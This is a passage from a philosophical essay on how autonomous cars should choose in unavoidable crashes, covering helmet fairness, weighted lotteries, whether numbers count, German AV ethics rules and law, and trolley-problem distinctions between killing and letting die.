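The helmeted rider can complain that her helmet raises her risk of dying in this crash. Without it, the two swerves would be equally bad, at 0.45 expected deaths each, and she would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car broke ties at random. With it, the car swerves into her, and her chance of dying is 27%. The helmet benefits only the other rider, whose risk falls from 22.5% to zero.

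A consequentialist can reply that the example covers a single crash, whereas designers are choosing a rule for a whole fleet and must consider how people will respond to it. If riders learn that cars are programmed to hit helmeted riders rather than unhelmeted ones, some will stop wearing helmets, and more will die in ordinary crashes. A designer who cares only about the number of deaths would therefore make the car ignore helmets, which would give the helmeted rider the protection she wants without any appeal to fairness.

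Whether this reply works depends on the size of the effect. In a hypothetical country with a million motorcyclists, 900,000 wear helmets. Each rider has a 2 in 1,000 chance per year of a severe crash, in which a helmet cuts the risk of death from 50% to 30%. Ten dilemmas like the one above happen each year. If a car ignores helmets and chooses between the riders at random, the expected number of deaths is 0.36, the average of 0.27 and 0.45. Aiming for the helmeted rider therefore saves 0.09 lives per dilemma, or 0.9 a year. Each rider who gives up a helmet adds 0.0004 expected deaths a year, so the saving disappears if 2,250 riders do so, or one in 400 of those who now wear one.

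That is a small number, and news coverage alone might persuade one rider in 400 to stop wearing a helmet. But a rider who compared the risks would keep wearing hers, because it lowers her annual risk of death by about 400 in a million, while the cars that aim for helmeted riders add at most 3 in a million. The consequentialist reply therefore protects her only if enough other riders overreact and give up their helmets. If they are all well informed, the same reasoning favours aiming for her, and her complaint is as strong as before.

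The designer might instead try to encourage helmets by aiming for riders without them. This would kill 0.18 more people per dilemma, on average, than swerving left, or 1.8 more a year, so 4,500 of the 100,000 bareheaded riders would have to start wearing helmets to save as many lives as the rule takes. Helmets would already cut these riders' yearly risk of death by 400 in a million, and they don't wear them, so an extra risk of about 45 in a million is unlikely to persuade many of them. The rule would also, in effect, punish riders with death, without a trial, for something that is legal in some places.

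### Choosing people by their traits

A harm-minimising car would also respond to traits that, unlike wearing a helmet, people cannot change, because the same impact is more dangerous for some bodies than for others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car must hit one of two people. An 80-year-old has a 60% chance of dying if hit and would otherwise live another 10 years, while a 20-year-old has a 30% chance of dying and would otherwise live another 60. The car should hit the 20-year-old if it is minimising expected deaths, but the 80-year-old if it is minimising expected years of life lost, because that loss is 6 years rather than 18. Someone therefore has to choose the unit of harm before a car can minimise it. Many people want cars to spare the young, but a public preference doesn't show that either unit is fair.

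A consequentialist will point out that doctors also take people's traits into account. When intensive care beds are short, hospitals may give priority to the patients most likely to benefit, and few people call this an insult to the others. Critics answer that many moral theories distinguish between distributing help, as a doctor does, and deciding whom to hit, as the car would. They add that a whole fleet designed to swerve towards sturdy-looking pedestrians would put those people at extra risk every time they went out, which a single driver's swerve does not do.

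The accuracy of the car's estimates matters. Suppose two helmeted riders have true risks of death of 30% and 31%, and each of the car's estimates has a standard deviation of five percentage points. The car will correctly identify the rider at lower risk only about 56% of the time. Compared with tossing a coin, following the estimates would save about one life in 2,000 such crashes. In the original example, where the helmet makes a difference of 20 points, the car would rank the riders correctly more than 99% of the time. The objection that tiny differences decide who dies is therefore a good one against some uses of the rule, but it doesn't apply to the helmet case.

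Random errors do less damage to fairness than systematic ones. If the estimates vary randomly from one reading to the next, nearly equal riders each happen to get a fair chance of escaping. But if the software overrates the toughness of tall people by two points, every car in the fleet will hit the tall rider when the choice is close. A designer could prevent this by treating small differences as ties and breaking them at random. The drawback is that such ties aren't transitive. Rider A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A and C differ too much to tie. The same problem arose for the driver who ignored small differences in risk when passing a cyclist.

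### Tossing a coin

If random choice is fair for near-ties, the car might use it for the two riders as well. Choosing between them with equal probability would lead to 0.36 expected deaths per crash. That is 0.09 more than the minimum, or about one extra death in every eleven such crashes.

The even lottery gives both riders the same chance of being hit, but the helmeted rider has a 13.5% chance of dying and the other rider 22.5%. To equalise these risks, the car would have to swerve left, towards the helmeted rider, 62.5% of the time. Each rider would then have about a 17% chance of dying, and expected deaths would fall to 0.34.

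| Method | Risk of death, rider with helmet | Risk of death, rider without | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve left | 27% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Weighted lottery (left 62.5% of the time) | 17% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Even lottery | 13.5% | 22.5% | 0.36 |
| Always swerve right | 0% | 45% | 0.45 |

The philosopher John Broome's account of fairness helps in choosing between the two lotteries. He argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When only one person can have a good, a lottery partly satisfies each claim by giving each claimant a chance. The rider without a helmet faces a higher risk from a collision (45% against 27%), so she seems to have the stronger claim to be spared. Giving each rider a chance of being spared in proportion to those figures produces the weighted lottery. But part of her risk comes from her decision to ride without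 a helmet. Someone who thinks she should bear the consequences of that decision will count only the 27% she would have faced with a helmet. The two claims are then equal, and the lottery should be even.

Both lotteries need a justification because they lead to more expected deaths than the minimising rule. The helmeted rider would choose the even lottery over the minimising rule, and the other rider would choose the reverse. Someone with an equal chance of being either rider would prefer the minimising rule, because their risk of death would be 13.5% instead of 18% under the even lottery. The case for a lottery therefore depends on real riders not having that equal chance, since the helmeted rider can say that she never had a share in the minimising rule's benefit.

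That complaint has some weight, but it can be outweighed. If one rider were certain to die and the other would only break a wrist, almost nobody would toss a coin. If the risks of death were 30% and 31%, a lottery would cause almost no extra deaths, and choosing the same rider every time would be hard to defend. The helmet case falls between these. A lottery there would cause one extra death in eleven crashes, which is a lot to accept for a chance that the helmeted rider would lose half the time, but someone could accept it without having miscalculated.

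Drawing lots is technically easy, because a program can generate a random number and record it for investigators, but explaining the result to a bereaved family would be harder.

### Whether numbers count

If the car brakes, each pedestrian has a 30% chance of dying (60% × 50%), while if it swerves left, the rider has a 27% chance. These individual risks are almost the same, so almost the only reason to swerve is that there are two pedestrians and one rider.

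In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued that the fact that one group is larger gives no reason to save it. He imagined six people who will die without a drug. One, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek would toss a coin, so that everyone has a 50% chance of surviving. He reasoned that each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and he saw no point of view from which these separate losses combine into a larger one. He added that if David owned the drug, he could use it to save himself without wronging anyone. If the five deaths were simply a worse outcome, which everyone had a duty to prevent, David would have to give the drug away.

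Derek Parfit replied that morality may allow people to give their own lives extra weight, but that a stranger deciding who gets a drug has no such excuse. His reply also applies to an AV, since its software has no life of its own to protect.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed an objection that does not add harms together. Suppose a pedestrian and a rider face equal risks, and the car can protect only one of them. Their claims balance, so a coin toss is reasonable. If a second pedestrian is then in danger beside the first and the car still tosses a coin, he can complain that his life made no difference to the decision. To take him into account, the car has to let his presence break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected that this argument does combine claims, because the second pedestrian's claim tips the balance only when it is considered together with the first's.

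A weighted lottery is a compromise that would give the two pedestrians a two-thirds chance of being spared and the rider a one-third chance. In the example, this leads to 0.38 expected deaths, compared with about 0.44 for an even coin toss and 0.27 for always swerving left. Everyone's life affects the odds, but the car would sometimes deliberately choose the option with more expected deaths.

Few philosophers have fully accepted Taurek's view, and the tie-breaking argument gives a good reason not to. It supports saving the greater number when the people on each side face similar losses, without assuming that two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one. This does not settle whether the car may swerve. The rider was not in its path, so a constraint against redirecting danger could forbid swerving even if numbers count.

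### Many small injuries and one death

If harms add up without limit, enough small ones must outweigh a death. A single crash rarely involves enough people for this to matter, but a setting used across a fleet can affect enough. Driverless shuttle buses carry standing passengers, who may fall when the bus brakes hard. Suppose that more sensitive emergency brakes would save one pedestrian a year across a fleet but cause 5,000 bruises among passengers. If the designers count a death as equal to 10,000 bruises, they should choose the sensitive brakes. If the brakes would instead cause 20,000 bruises, the same weighting means they should reject them and accept the pedestrian's death.

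Scanlon uses his best-known example to argue that this is wrong. Jones, a technician, is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

Alastair Norcross defended the opposite view using the example of speed limits. A much lower national limit would save many lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience to a great many drivers. Most people don't think governments are obliged to impose one, so they seem to accept that small benefits to many can outweigh some deaths. Scanlon's supporters can answer that the higher limit exposes each person to a small risk in return for a benefit they share. If the shuttles serve a town of a million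 people, the less sensitive brakes give each resident a one-in-a-million chance of dying and spare each, on average, a 2% chance of a bruise. Many might accept that exchange, but nobody could offer it to a particular pedestrian already in front of the shuttle.

Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have both defended a middle position in which a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is serious enough by comparison. On this view, losing a leg is close enough to death to count, but a bruise is not. But a series of small steps connects death to bruises. Some number of people losing both legs seems worse than one death, a larger number losing one leg seems worse than that, and so on through broken legs and sprained ankles down to bruises. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of bruises is worse than a death. Defenders of the middle position must either give up transitivity or find a step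 where no number of the smaller harms is worse than the larger ones. A car programmed to minimise harm avoids this problem because it would count enough bruises as worse than a death.

### What German law requires

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) addressed several of these questions before any law did. A former constitutional judge led the group, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop. Rule 7 of the commission's report puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8 states that programmers cannot standardise real choices between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way.

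Rule 9, which bears directly on the two riders, forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable under the rule. It bars people who take part in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who don't.

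The Commission reconciles the ban on offsetting with allowing a car to reduce the number of victims by reasoning that nobody knows who the victims will be when the programmers write the software. If the software lowers every road user's risk equally, it was beforehand in the interest of everyone, including the people it later kills. The report compares this with compulsory vaccination, which protects people in general but harms a few whom nobody can identify in advance. In an interview for TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a member of the Commission, used the same point to explain why the rule doesn't conflict with a 2006 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent people on board, even to save many more on the ground. Lütge's answer is that we can identify the passengers on the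 plane.

This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the court struck down a statute, which parliament had also passed before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane. The cases do differ in that a minister would later have had to give the order, knowing that particular people were on board, whereas no human makes a second decision just before an AV crashes.

The condition that everyone's risk must fall in equal measure also has consequences that the Commission does not discuss. A rule of steering towards helmeted riders fails the condition. In the imaginary country above, it doubles a helmeted rider's risk of dying in such a dilemma, from 1.5 to 3 in a million a year, compared with an even lottery. A rule of sparing the larger group may fail too, because a courier who always rides alone benefits less from it than a family that travels together.

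The report leaves open what the car should do about the two pedestrians. It says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, even when that is the only way to save them, which counts against swerving into either rider. It adds that if several people are already in immediate danger, it may be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not fully agree on this point and recommended further study.

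The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Legislation for driverless vehicles followed in 2021. The main provision appears in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that the federal government sent to parliament. Under § 1e(2), an AV must have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

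- It is designed to avoid and reduce damage.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal features.

A committee of Germany's federal parliament recommended passing the bill with amendments. The bill's wording contains neither the ban on offsetting victims nor the permission to reduce their number, so a car programmed to minimise the number of victims seems compatible with the text. But the explanatory notes require any rule for dilemmas to respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life. The judgment about hijacked planes was based on the same guarantees.

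The Bundesregierung gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution only as examples of personal features, so a helmet could also count as one. On a narrow reading, a helmet is equipment, and the car may aim for the rider wearing one. On a wide reading, the car must ignore helmets and use one average risk for both riders. If that average is 40%, each swerve scores 0.36, and something other than the riders' chances of survival has to break the tie.

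Giving life the highest priority creates a problem if no number of injuries can outweigh a death. Every manoeuvre carries some risk of killing someone, so a car that followed this rule strictly would accept twenty certain broken legs to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a death. The Commission noticed a related problem with property, since damage to a road tanker or a city's power supply can indirectly injure people. It kept the simple ranking because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

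The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the transport ministry's regulation on approving and operating AVs, added more detailed requirements. The car must detect people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to all of them under § 1e(2), and carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result. It must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by swerving without endangering anyone else. Neither is possible in the example, so the car has to weigh the risks, and the regulation gives no formula for doing so. The regulation does set a rule for one conflict that the example leaves out. If the car can save its own occupants only by endangering the lives of other people, it may not put protecting its occupants ahead of protecting those people.

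The regulation also limits vehicles that carry standing passengers to an acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared on level ground. They may exceed this limit when the risks to passengers and other people make it necessary, and the manufacturer has to judge when that is.

Later changes have mostly concerned other matters. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists a 2025 regulation that allows people to drive vehicles by remote control and describes a 2026 bill that would simplify the legal terms for automated driving. Parliament amended the approval regulation on 12 May 2026, but it still contains the duty to weigh risks under § 1e(2) and the rule about occupants. Manufacturers must also give the Federal Motor Transport Authority access to their software and algorithms on request. Its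 officials could search a written cost function for a term that refers to helmets, but with a learned planner they would have to test whether the car treats the two riders differently.

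## Killing, letting die and using people as a means

The argument for a harm-minimising car assumes that only the expected harm of each option matters. The best-known evidence against that assumption is Foot's pair of cases about the trolley driver and the surgeon, now usually called Trolley Driver and Transplant. In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes the surgeon's potential victim as a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up and refuses to give up his organs. Everyone she asked thought that the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate, although someone who counts only deaths would have to give the same answer in both cases.

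Foot's paper, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), compares the driver with a judge. Rioters will kill five hostages unless the court punishes someone for a crime, and the judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot explained why people judge the two cases differently by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people, for example by killing or robbing them, from positive duties to help them, such as a parent's duty to feed a child. She held that negative duties are stricter, so in general nobody may injure one person in order to help others. Someone who cannot avoid injuring people should injure as few as possible.

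The driver will break a negative duty whatever he does, so he should steer towards the one workman. The judge and the surgeon can keep their negative duties by doing nothing, though they then fail to help five people. Foot pointed out that even the strictest positive duty doesn't justify murder, since parents may not kill someone to get food for their starving children. But she did not claim that injuring one person to help others is wrong no matter how many lives are at stake.

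When a car's own brakes fail and it will kill either five people or one, Foot's principle and harm minimisation both imply that it should steer towards the one. The two principles conflict when the danger comes from elsewhere and the car could stop it only by killing someone.

### Aiming at a death and foreseeing it

Foot was arguing against an older explanation, the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. The doctrine distinguishes what people directly intend, as an end or as a means, from what they merely foresee. It holds that causing a foreseen harm is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm intentionally would be wrong. If the workman on the side track finds a foothold on the tunnel wall and survives, the driver's plan has still worked, and he has no reason to kill the man. The judge's plan requires a death, so he would have to find another way to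 kill his victim if the man survived the hanging.

Foot's counterexample is a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas. The process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. His death would not help anyone, so it is only a foreseen side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot's own principle explains why, because the staff would be injuring one patient to help five.

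The doctrine also needs a rule about how closely a harm must be connected to a person's aim before it counts as intended. Foot describes cavers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the cave mouth while the water rises. They could use dynamite to blast him out and claim that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death. She thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say how close the connection must be.

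In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) adds a case in which a driver turns the trolley only because the man on the side track is his enemy. His motive is vile, but a decent driver would be permitted to do the same thing. If so, the driver's intentions matter to how we judge his character, but not to whether he may turn. The same objection has some force for cars, since a pedestrian has little reason to care what the engineers hoped for when they wrote the software.

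### The bystander and the loop

Thomson restated Foot's explanation as two claims:

- (I) Killing one is worse than letting five die.
- (II) Killing five is worse than killing one.

Thomson tested claim (I) on a case where the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. The passer-by can throw the switch and kill one workman, or do nothing and let five die. Claim (I) implies that she must not throw it, but Thomson believed that throwing it is permissible.

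The second claim faces a problem if the surgeon in Transplant caused the five patients' organ failure himself, by carelessly giving them the wrong drug. He will have killed five people if they die, but only one if he cuts up the young man. Claim (II) therefore seems to favour the operation, which is still plainly wrong. Thomson considered a narrower principle, (II′), under which someone who must choose between doing something here and now that will kill five and doing something else here and now that will kill one should kill the one. This covers the driver but not the surgeon, who gave the patients the drug months ago. She admitted that it is puzzling why the present tense should matter so much.

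A more promising idea, which goes back to Kant, is that the surgeon uses the young man merely as a means. Thomson suggested that an agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person vanished just beforehand. The surgeon could not save the five without the young man's body, but the bystander could still save them if the side track were empty.

Thomson's loop case is a problem for this test. The side track curves back to rejoin the main one. A trolley turned onto it would hit the five from the other side if the workman there were not heavy enough to stop it, so the bystander needs him on the track to save them. Some people are more uneasy about turning the trolley in this case, but Thomson could not believe that an extra piece of track made a major moral difference. If she was right, an agent may sometimes kill a person whose body the plan requires.

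The test has another weakness in traffic. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is rolling towards two people on a crossing. An AV whose own passengers are safe could push the occupied car in front of it into the lorry's path, stopping the lorry but killing the car's driver. This looks very much like using someone, even though the AV's plan needs only the car and would work just as well if the driver vanished. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard mentions a similar version of the footbridge case, where the victim is inside a metal sphere whose weight stops the trolley. Many people on the road are inside heavy metal vehicles, so a ban on using people's bodies would protect them less than it seems to.

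### Thomson's change of mind

In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley. She imagined a bystander with a three-way switch, who can let the five die, send the trolley right and kill a workman, or send it left and kill himself. Thomson argued that he may not kill the workman to save the five if he could save them by dying himself. He may let the five die, since nobody has to give up their life for strangers. In the original case he cannot sacrifice himself, but if he would not have done so even if he could, he may not sacrifice the workman, who has not agreed to die and has no duty to.

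The driver's position is different, because he will kill five people if he does not turn. Thomson compared him to a motorist with failed brakes who can go straight on and kill five, steer right and kill one, or steer left and kill himself. If he took his hands off the wheel, he would still kill the five, not merely let them die. According to Kamm, Thomson thinks a driver with this third option must take it. This duty of self-sacrifice does not apply to an AV's software, which has no life to give up and would kill a passenger who was not driving if it steered left.

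Kamm rejects Thomson's argument about the bystander. She thinks a person may put a shield around the five even though it will deflect the trolley towards someone else, and even though he would not have to put it up if it would deflect the trolley towards himself. Similarly, a witness may give evidence that convicts a defendant, although she is not obliged to testify against herself. People can therefore be entitled to impose some burdens on others that they would refuse to bear themselves. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, also concludes that Thomson's later view is mistaken.

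Kamm also thinks that both Foot and Thomson give the driver too much freedom. Suppose he can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a fat man off a bridge in front of it. He would be killing one person instead of five, here and now, as (II′) requires, but toppling the man seems as bad as killing the patient in Transplant. Kamm thinks the driver also must not stop the trolley by setting off a bomb if a flying fragment will kill a bystander.

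On her view, trolley cases therefore show that people may sometimes kill to save a greater number, depending on *how* they come to kill. Anyone may redirect the trolley, whether driver or bystander, though perhaps only the driver has a duty to. The workman may resist, even by sending the trolley back. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007) she explained the difference between the trolley and the bomb roughly as follows. Once the trolley turns away, the five are out of danger, and the same turn kills the one. The bomb is only a means to making the five safe, and it kills the bystander as a side effect.

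Applied to cars, Kamm's distinction would let a car swerve out of its lane towards one person but forbid it to stop itself by ramming scaffolding that will fall on one person. Each manoeuvre would kill one stranger, whose death helps nobody. Many people who find the fat man's case obvious will feel little difference between these manoeuvres, which makes the distinction a weak basis for regulating cars.

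### The skidding motorcyclist

Keeling offers a case in which the car's position is more like a bystander's. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the AV brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians. If the AV accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but save the crowd. A harm-minimising car must ram him. Keeling presumes that the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to step in and kill would be too demanding. He cites no survey, but most people would probably agree.

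The important difference between the motorcyclist and the surgeon's young man is that the motorcyclist is the danger. If he vanished, the crowd would be safe, so the car does not need him in order to save them. Kamm describes the constraint on harming as protecting people who threaten no one, and Foot allowed that it may matter whether a person's presence is what threatens the others. Someone could therefore condemn the surgeon and still permit the car to ram the motorcyclist, much as the law often permits force in defence of other people. Keeling's case is good evidence that ramming is not required, but weaker evidence that it is forbidden. The shunted driver threatens nobody, so her case is a clearer example of a killing the constraint should rule out.

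Woollard doubts that even a requirement to ram him would be too demanding, at least when nobody is inside the car. People may sometimes refuse to help because their bodies and belongings would not really be theirs if others could call on them at any time. An empty car has no such claim. Its programmers have to specify some response to the skid anyway, and specifying "accelerate" is no more demanding for them than specifying "brake". Woollard thinks regulators could make ramming a condition of allowing such cars on the road if it were generally accepted as permissible and carried no legal risk. She leaves open whether ramming would wrong the motorcyclist.

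Her view changes if the car has passengers and could protect the crowd only by putting itself in the way. The passengers would not be sacrificing themselves, because someone else's software would be moving their bodies into danger. The case then depends on the passengers' protection against being harmed, rather than on a human driver's permission to stay out of the way.

Uncertainty strengthens the case against ramming. Suppose the AV calculates a 40% chance that the motorcyclist's skid will reach three people on the pavement and kill them all. If the AV brakes, the expected number of deaths is 1.2. If ramming is certain to kill the motorcyclist, who would otherwise survive, the expected number is one. A harm-minimising car would therefore ram him, although in 60% of such cases he would have slid to a halt without killing anybody.

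### Whether a car that keeps its course does harm

All these principles depend on whether an agent does harm or allows it. Woollard illustrates the distinction with Bob, who has a snakebite and must reach a hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob pushes it down a slope, where it crushes a man called Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob drives on although he could stop it by parking his car in its path. Bob does harm in the first version because a chain of events runs from his push to Victor's death. He allows harm in the second because his only connection to the death is that his car was not in the boulder's path.

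An AV that stays in its lane and hits someone is a less clear case. Lightning does not violate the rights of the person it strikes, and Woollard discusses a paper by Talbot and colleagues (2017) which argues that autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than human agents. They reason that acting intentionally requires beliefs and desires, that these require consciousness, and that machines are not conscious. On this view, a machine cannot wrong anyone. But they do not conclude that designers may build anything, because building a machine to kill a particular person is hardly better than killing her oneself.

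Woollard replies that people already treat some objects as extensions of whoever controls them. When a car skids towards a pedestrian and the terrified driver does nothing, we still say that the driver ran the pedestrian over. She thinks this way of speaking may be partly a convention so familiar that nobody notices it. There is no settled convention yet for driverless cars. One convention could treat the owner or manufacturer as doing what the car does, and another could treat the car itself as an agent.

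Woollard argues that some conventions would be unacceptable. She considers a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a very narrow road, with a pedestrian trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian. One person dies either way, so minimising harm doesn't favour either option. With two dying passengers, however, a harm-minimising car would drive over the pedestrian. Woollard says that any ethics permitting this is utterly implausible, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on does harm. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* gives a short version and traces the case to Kamm.

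A consequentialist could offer a different explanation, that people would be afraid to cross a road if cars were ready to run them over. This is a reasonable point about policy, but the car would still seem to wrong the pedestrian even if nobody ever found out. Woollard's convention therefore seems right. If driving straight on then counts as doing harm in the ordinary crash dilemma too, a car that stays in its lane and hits five people has killed them, whereas the bystander could be excused as having only let people die.

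### Staying in lane

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, nevertheless argues that an AV should not swerve around people in its path if that would put anyone else at risk. He claims that this holds even if it is right to turn the trolley. In his main example, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One correctly judges that she has time to cross an approaching car's lane, and runs. Five follow too late and are still in the lane. The last stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve into the other lane and hit the first runner, or mount the pavement and hit the person who waited.

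Most people find mounting the pavement especially bad, although it would kill no more people than swerving into the other lane. Lawlor explains this by calling the pavement a safe space, meaning that it limits what cars may do to reduce casualties, not that cars must actively protect it. He extends the idea to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, including the first runner in her empty lane and the car's passengers.

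Lawlor considered basing the rule on blame, since the five were careless, but decided against it because a car can't determine who is at fault. It might not detect whether people ran into the road or were blown there by a freak wind. Blame would also give an awkward answer when a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light and the car could avoid them by hitting a cyclist in the cycle lane, because the passenger did nothing wrong. Lawlor says the motorcyclist was responsible for keeping her safe, while the car is responsible for not swerving into the cyclist.

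In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) propose using Foot's and Thomson's work to distinguish people who are involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not. They consider this approach ethically and practically better than harm minimisation alone. Germany's Ethics Commission similarly barred people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't.

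The obvious objection to Lawlor's rule is that more people will die. If everyone's chance of being killed is lower when cars swerve, it seems irrational to want cars that don't. Lawlor answers that a lower average risk does not mean a lower risk for each person. Careful pedestrians might be safer if they could rely on cars to stay off the pavement, and the rule would give everyone a reason to be careful. He gives no data for this and says only that it can't be ruled out. His better answer is that people can reasonably vote against something that would benefit them, just as a patient waiting for a kidney may oppose killing healthy people for their organs.

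His argument is persuasive about the pavement but less so about the other lane. The first runner is standing in a road, where cars sometimes have to go, and she is there only because she crossed in front of this car. The rule also gives the same answer if the five in the lane are small children. Treating the inside of the car as a safe space is also disputable. Woollard reports Antti Kauppinen's view that users of driverless cars are responsible for creating the risk, so the cars should shift it from outsiders to their users. She agrees that responsibility for risk matters but suspects its role is more complicated.

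### Whether a planner could tell the difference

Lawlor's distinction would be the easiest of these to program, because an AV already has to detect where its lane ends and the pavement begins. An interviewee in Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* thinks it is possible to build a machine that might let people come to harm but would never steer into one person to spare five.

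Foot's principle also requires the planner to work out whether the car is the source of the danger. A planner that predicts how a scene will develop could rerun the prediction without its own car. If the five people in the road are then safe, the car is the danger, and it should kill as few people as possible. If the motorcyclist still skids into the crowd, the danger comes from elsewhere. The method is unreliable when there are several causes, for example if the motorcyclist lost his grip because the car had braked sharply in front of him.

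Thomson's test would work in much the same way. The planner would remove the person it is about to hit and check whether the manoeuvre still protects the others. The software would not need intentions or a concept of using someone. To catch the shunt, the planner would have to remove the occupied car together with its driver, so a programmer would need to decide what counts as part of a person. These checks would also take time, and a car has little of it just before a crash.

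A learned planner might behave as though it respected such distinctions without running any of these checks. That behavior could be hard to distinguish from a habit of doing nothing, like the omission bias that researchers have measured in language models. For example, a motorcyclist might survive because the car always brakes, not because it follows a principle against killing.

### A weight or a limit

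Designers who want a car to be reluctant to leave its lane can use a weight or an absolute limit. Suppose the planner counts each death it would cause by leaving the lane as three. It will swerve and kill one person to save five, because 3 is less than 5, but it will not do so to save two, because 3 is more than 2. An absolute limit forbids both swerves. Kamm calls such a limit a side constraint and stresses that people may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect it, rather than just weighing it against that good.

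Lawlor's truck example shows how much the two can differ. A truck suddenly appears in front of an AV carrying five people. If the AV stays on course, it has a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 1.8. If it swerves onto the pavement, it has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian, who would then have a 10% chance of dying, so the expected number is 0.01. The table compares three weights with an absolute limit.

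| Expected deaths if the car stays | Expected deaths if it swerves | Weight of 1 | Weight of 3 | Weight of 200 | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Swerve | Swerve | Stay | Stay |
| 2 | 1 | Swerve | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 1.8 (Lawlor's truck) | 0.01 | Swerve | Swerve | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 0.000001 | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve | Stay |

Lawlor thinks the car should not swerve in front of the truck. The German regulation's rule about occupants also favours not swerving. A weight must be above 180 to give this result, and a car with a weight of 200 would kill 199 people in its lane rather than one person outside it. An absolute limit removes the need to choose a number, but, as the last row shows, a car following it would let five people die to spare someone a one-in-a-million risk. Lawlor therefore makes an exception for negligible risks, but says only that these are far below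 1%.

### Scoring how a death came about

Keeling's broad definition of outcomes allows expected utility to include these distinctions. Suppose each death that the car allows scores −1 and each death that it causes scores −3. If the skidding motorcyclist is heading for a crowd of two, the car brakes and allows two deaths (−2) rather than ramming him (−3). If the crowd is five, it rams him, because −3 is better than −5. If the car's own brakes fail, it causes at least one death either way, so it steers towards one person (−3) and away from five (−15), as Foot recommends. The planner still maximises expected utility, so it is as consistent as any other.

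But under this scoring, a past mistake can become a reason to kill. In the case of the runaway lorry, the deaths of the two people on the crossing score −2 if the lorry's brakes failed by themselves, and shunting the car in front scores −3, so the AV does nothing. Now suppose the AV set the lorry rolling by clipping it a moment earlier. The two deaths would then be killings and score −6, so the AV would shunt the innocent driver into the lorry's path. This is the same mistake as allowing the careless surgeon to operate. Designers could correct it by counting deaths as killings only if they result from what the car does from now on, but they would then have to explain why the present tense matters, as Thomson did.

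They would also have to decide whose killings count. A constraint normally forbids each agent to kill, even to prevent someone else from killing more people. If every car in a fleet runs the same program, one car should kill a person to stop another from killing two if the score covers everything the program does, but not if it covers only a single car. Moral philosophy has mostly discussed agents who are separate people, so it gives no ready answer.

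The score also leaves out permission. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the trolley or leave it alone, whereas a planner that maximises a score has one best option unless there is a tie. This may matter less for cars than for people. If Woollard is right that an empty car has no body of its own to protect, there is less reason to give it a permission to refuse.

Uncertainty creates the most serious difficulty. In an expected-utility score, a 1% chance of killing someone counts only a hundredth as much as certainly killing them. Lawlor objects with a version of Transplant in which the surgeon can save the five through a procedure that has only a 1% chance of killing the young man. It still seems wrong to perform it without his consent. But if killing is weighted three times as heavily as letting die, the procedure scores −0.03 and letting the five die scores −5, so by this method the surgeon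 should go ahead. The procedure would score worse only if the weight were above 500.

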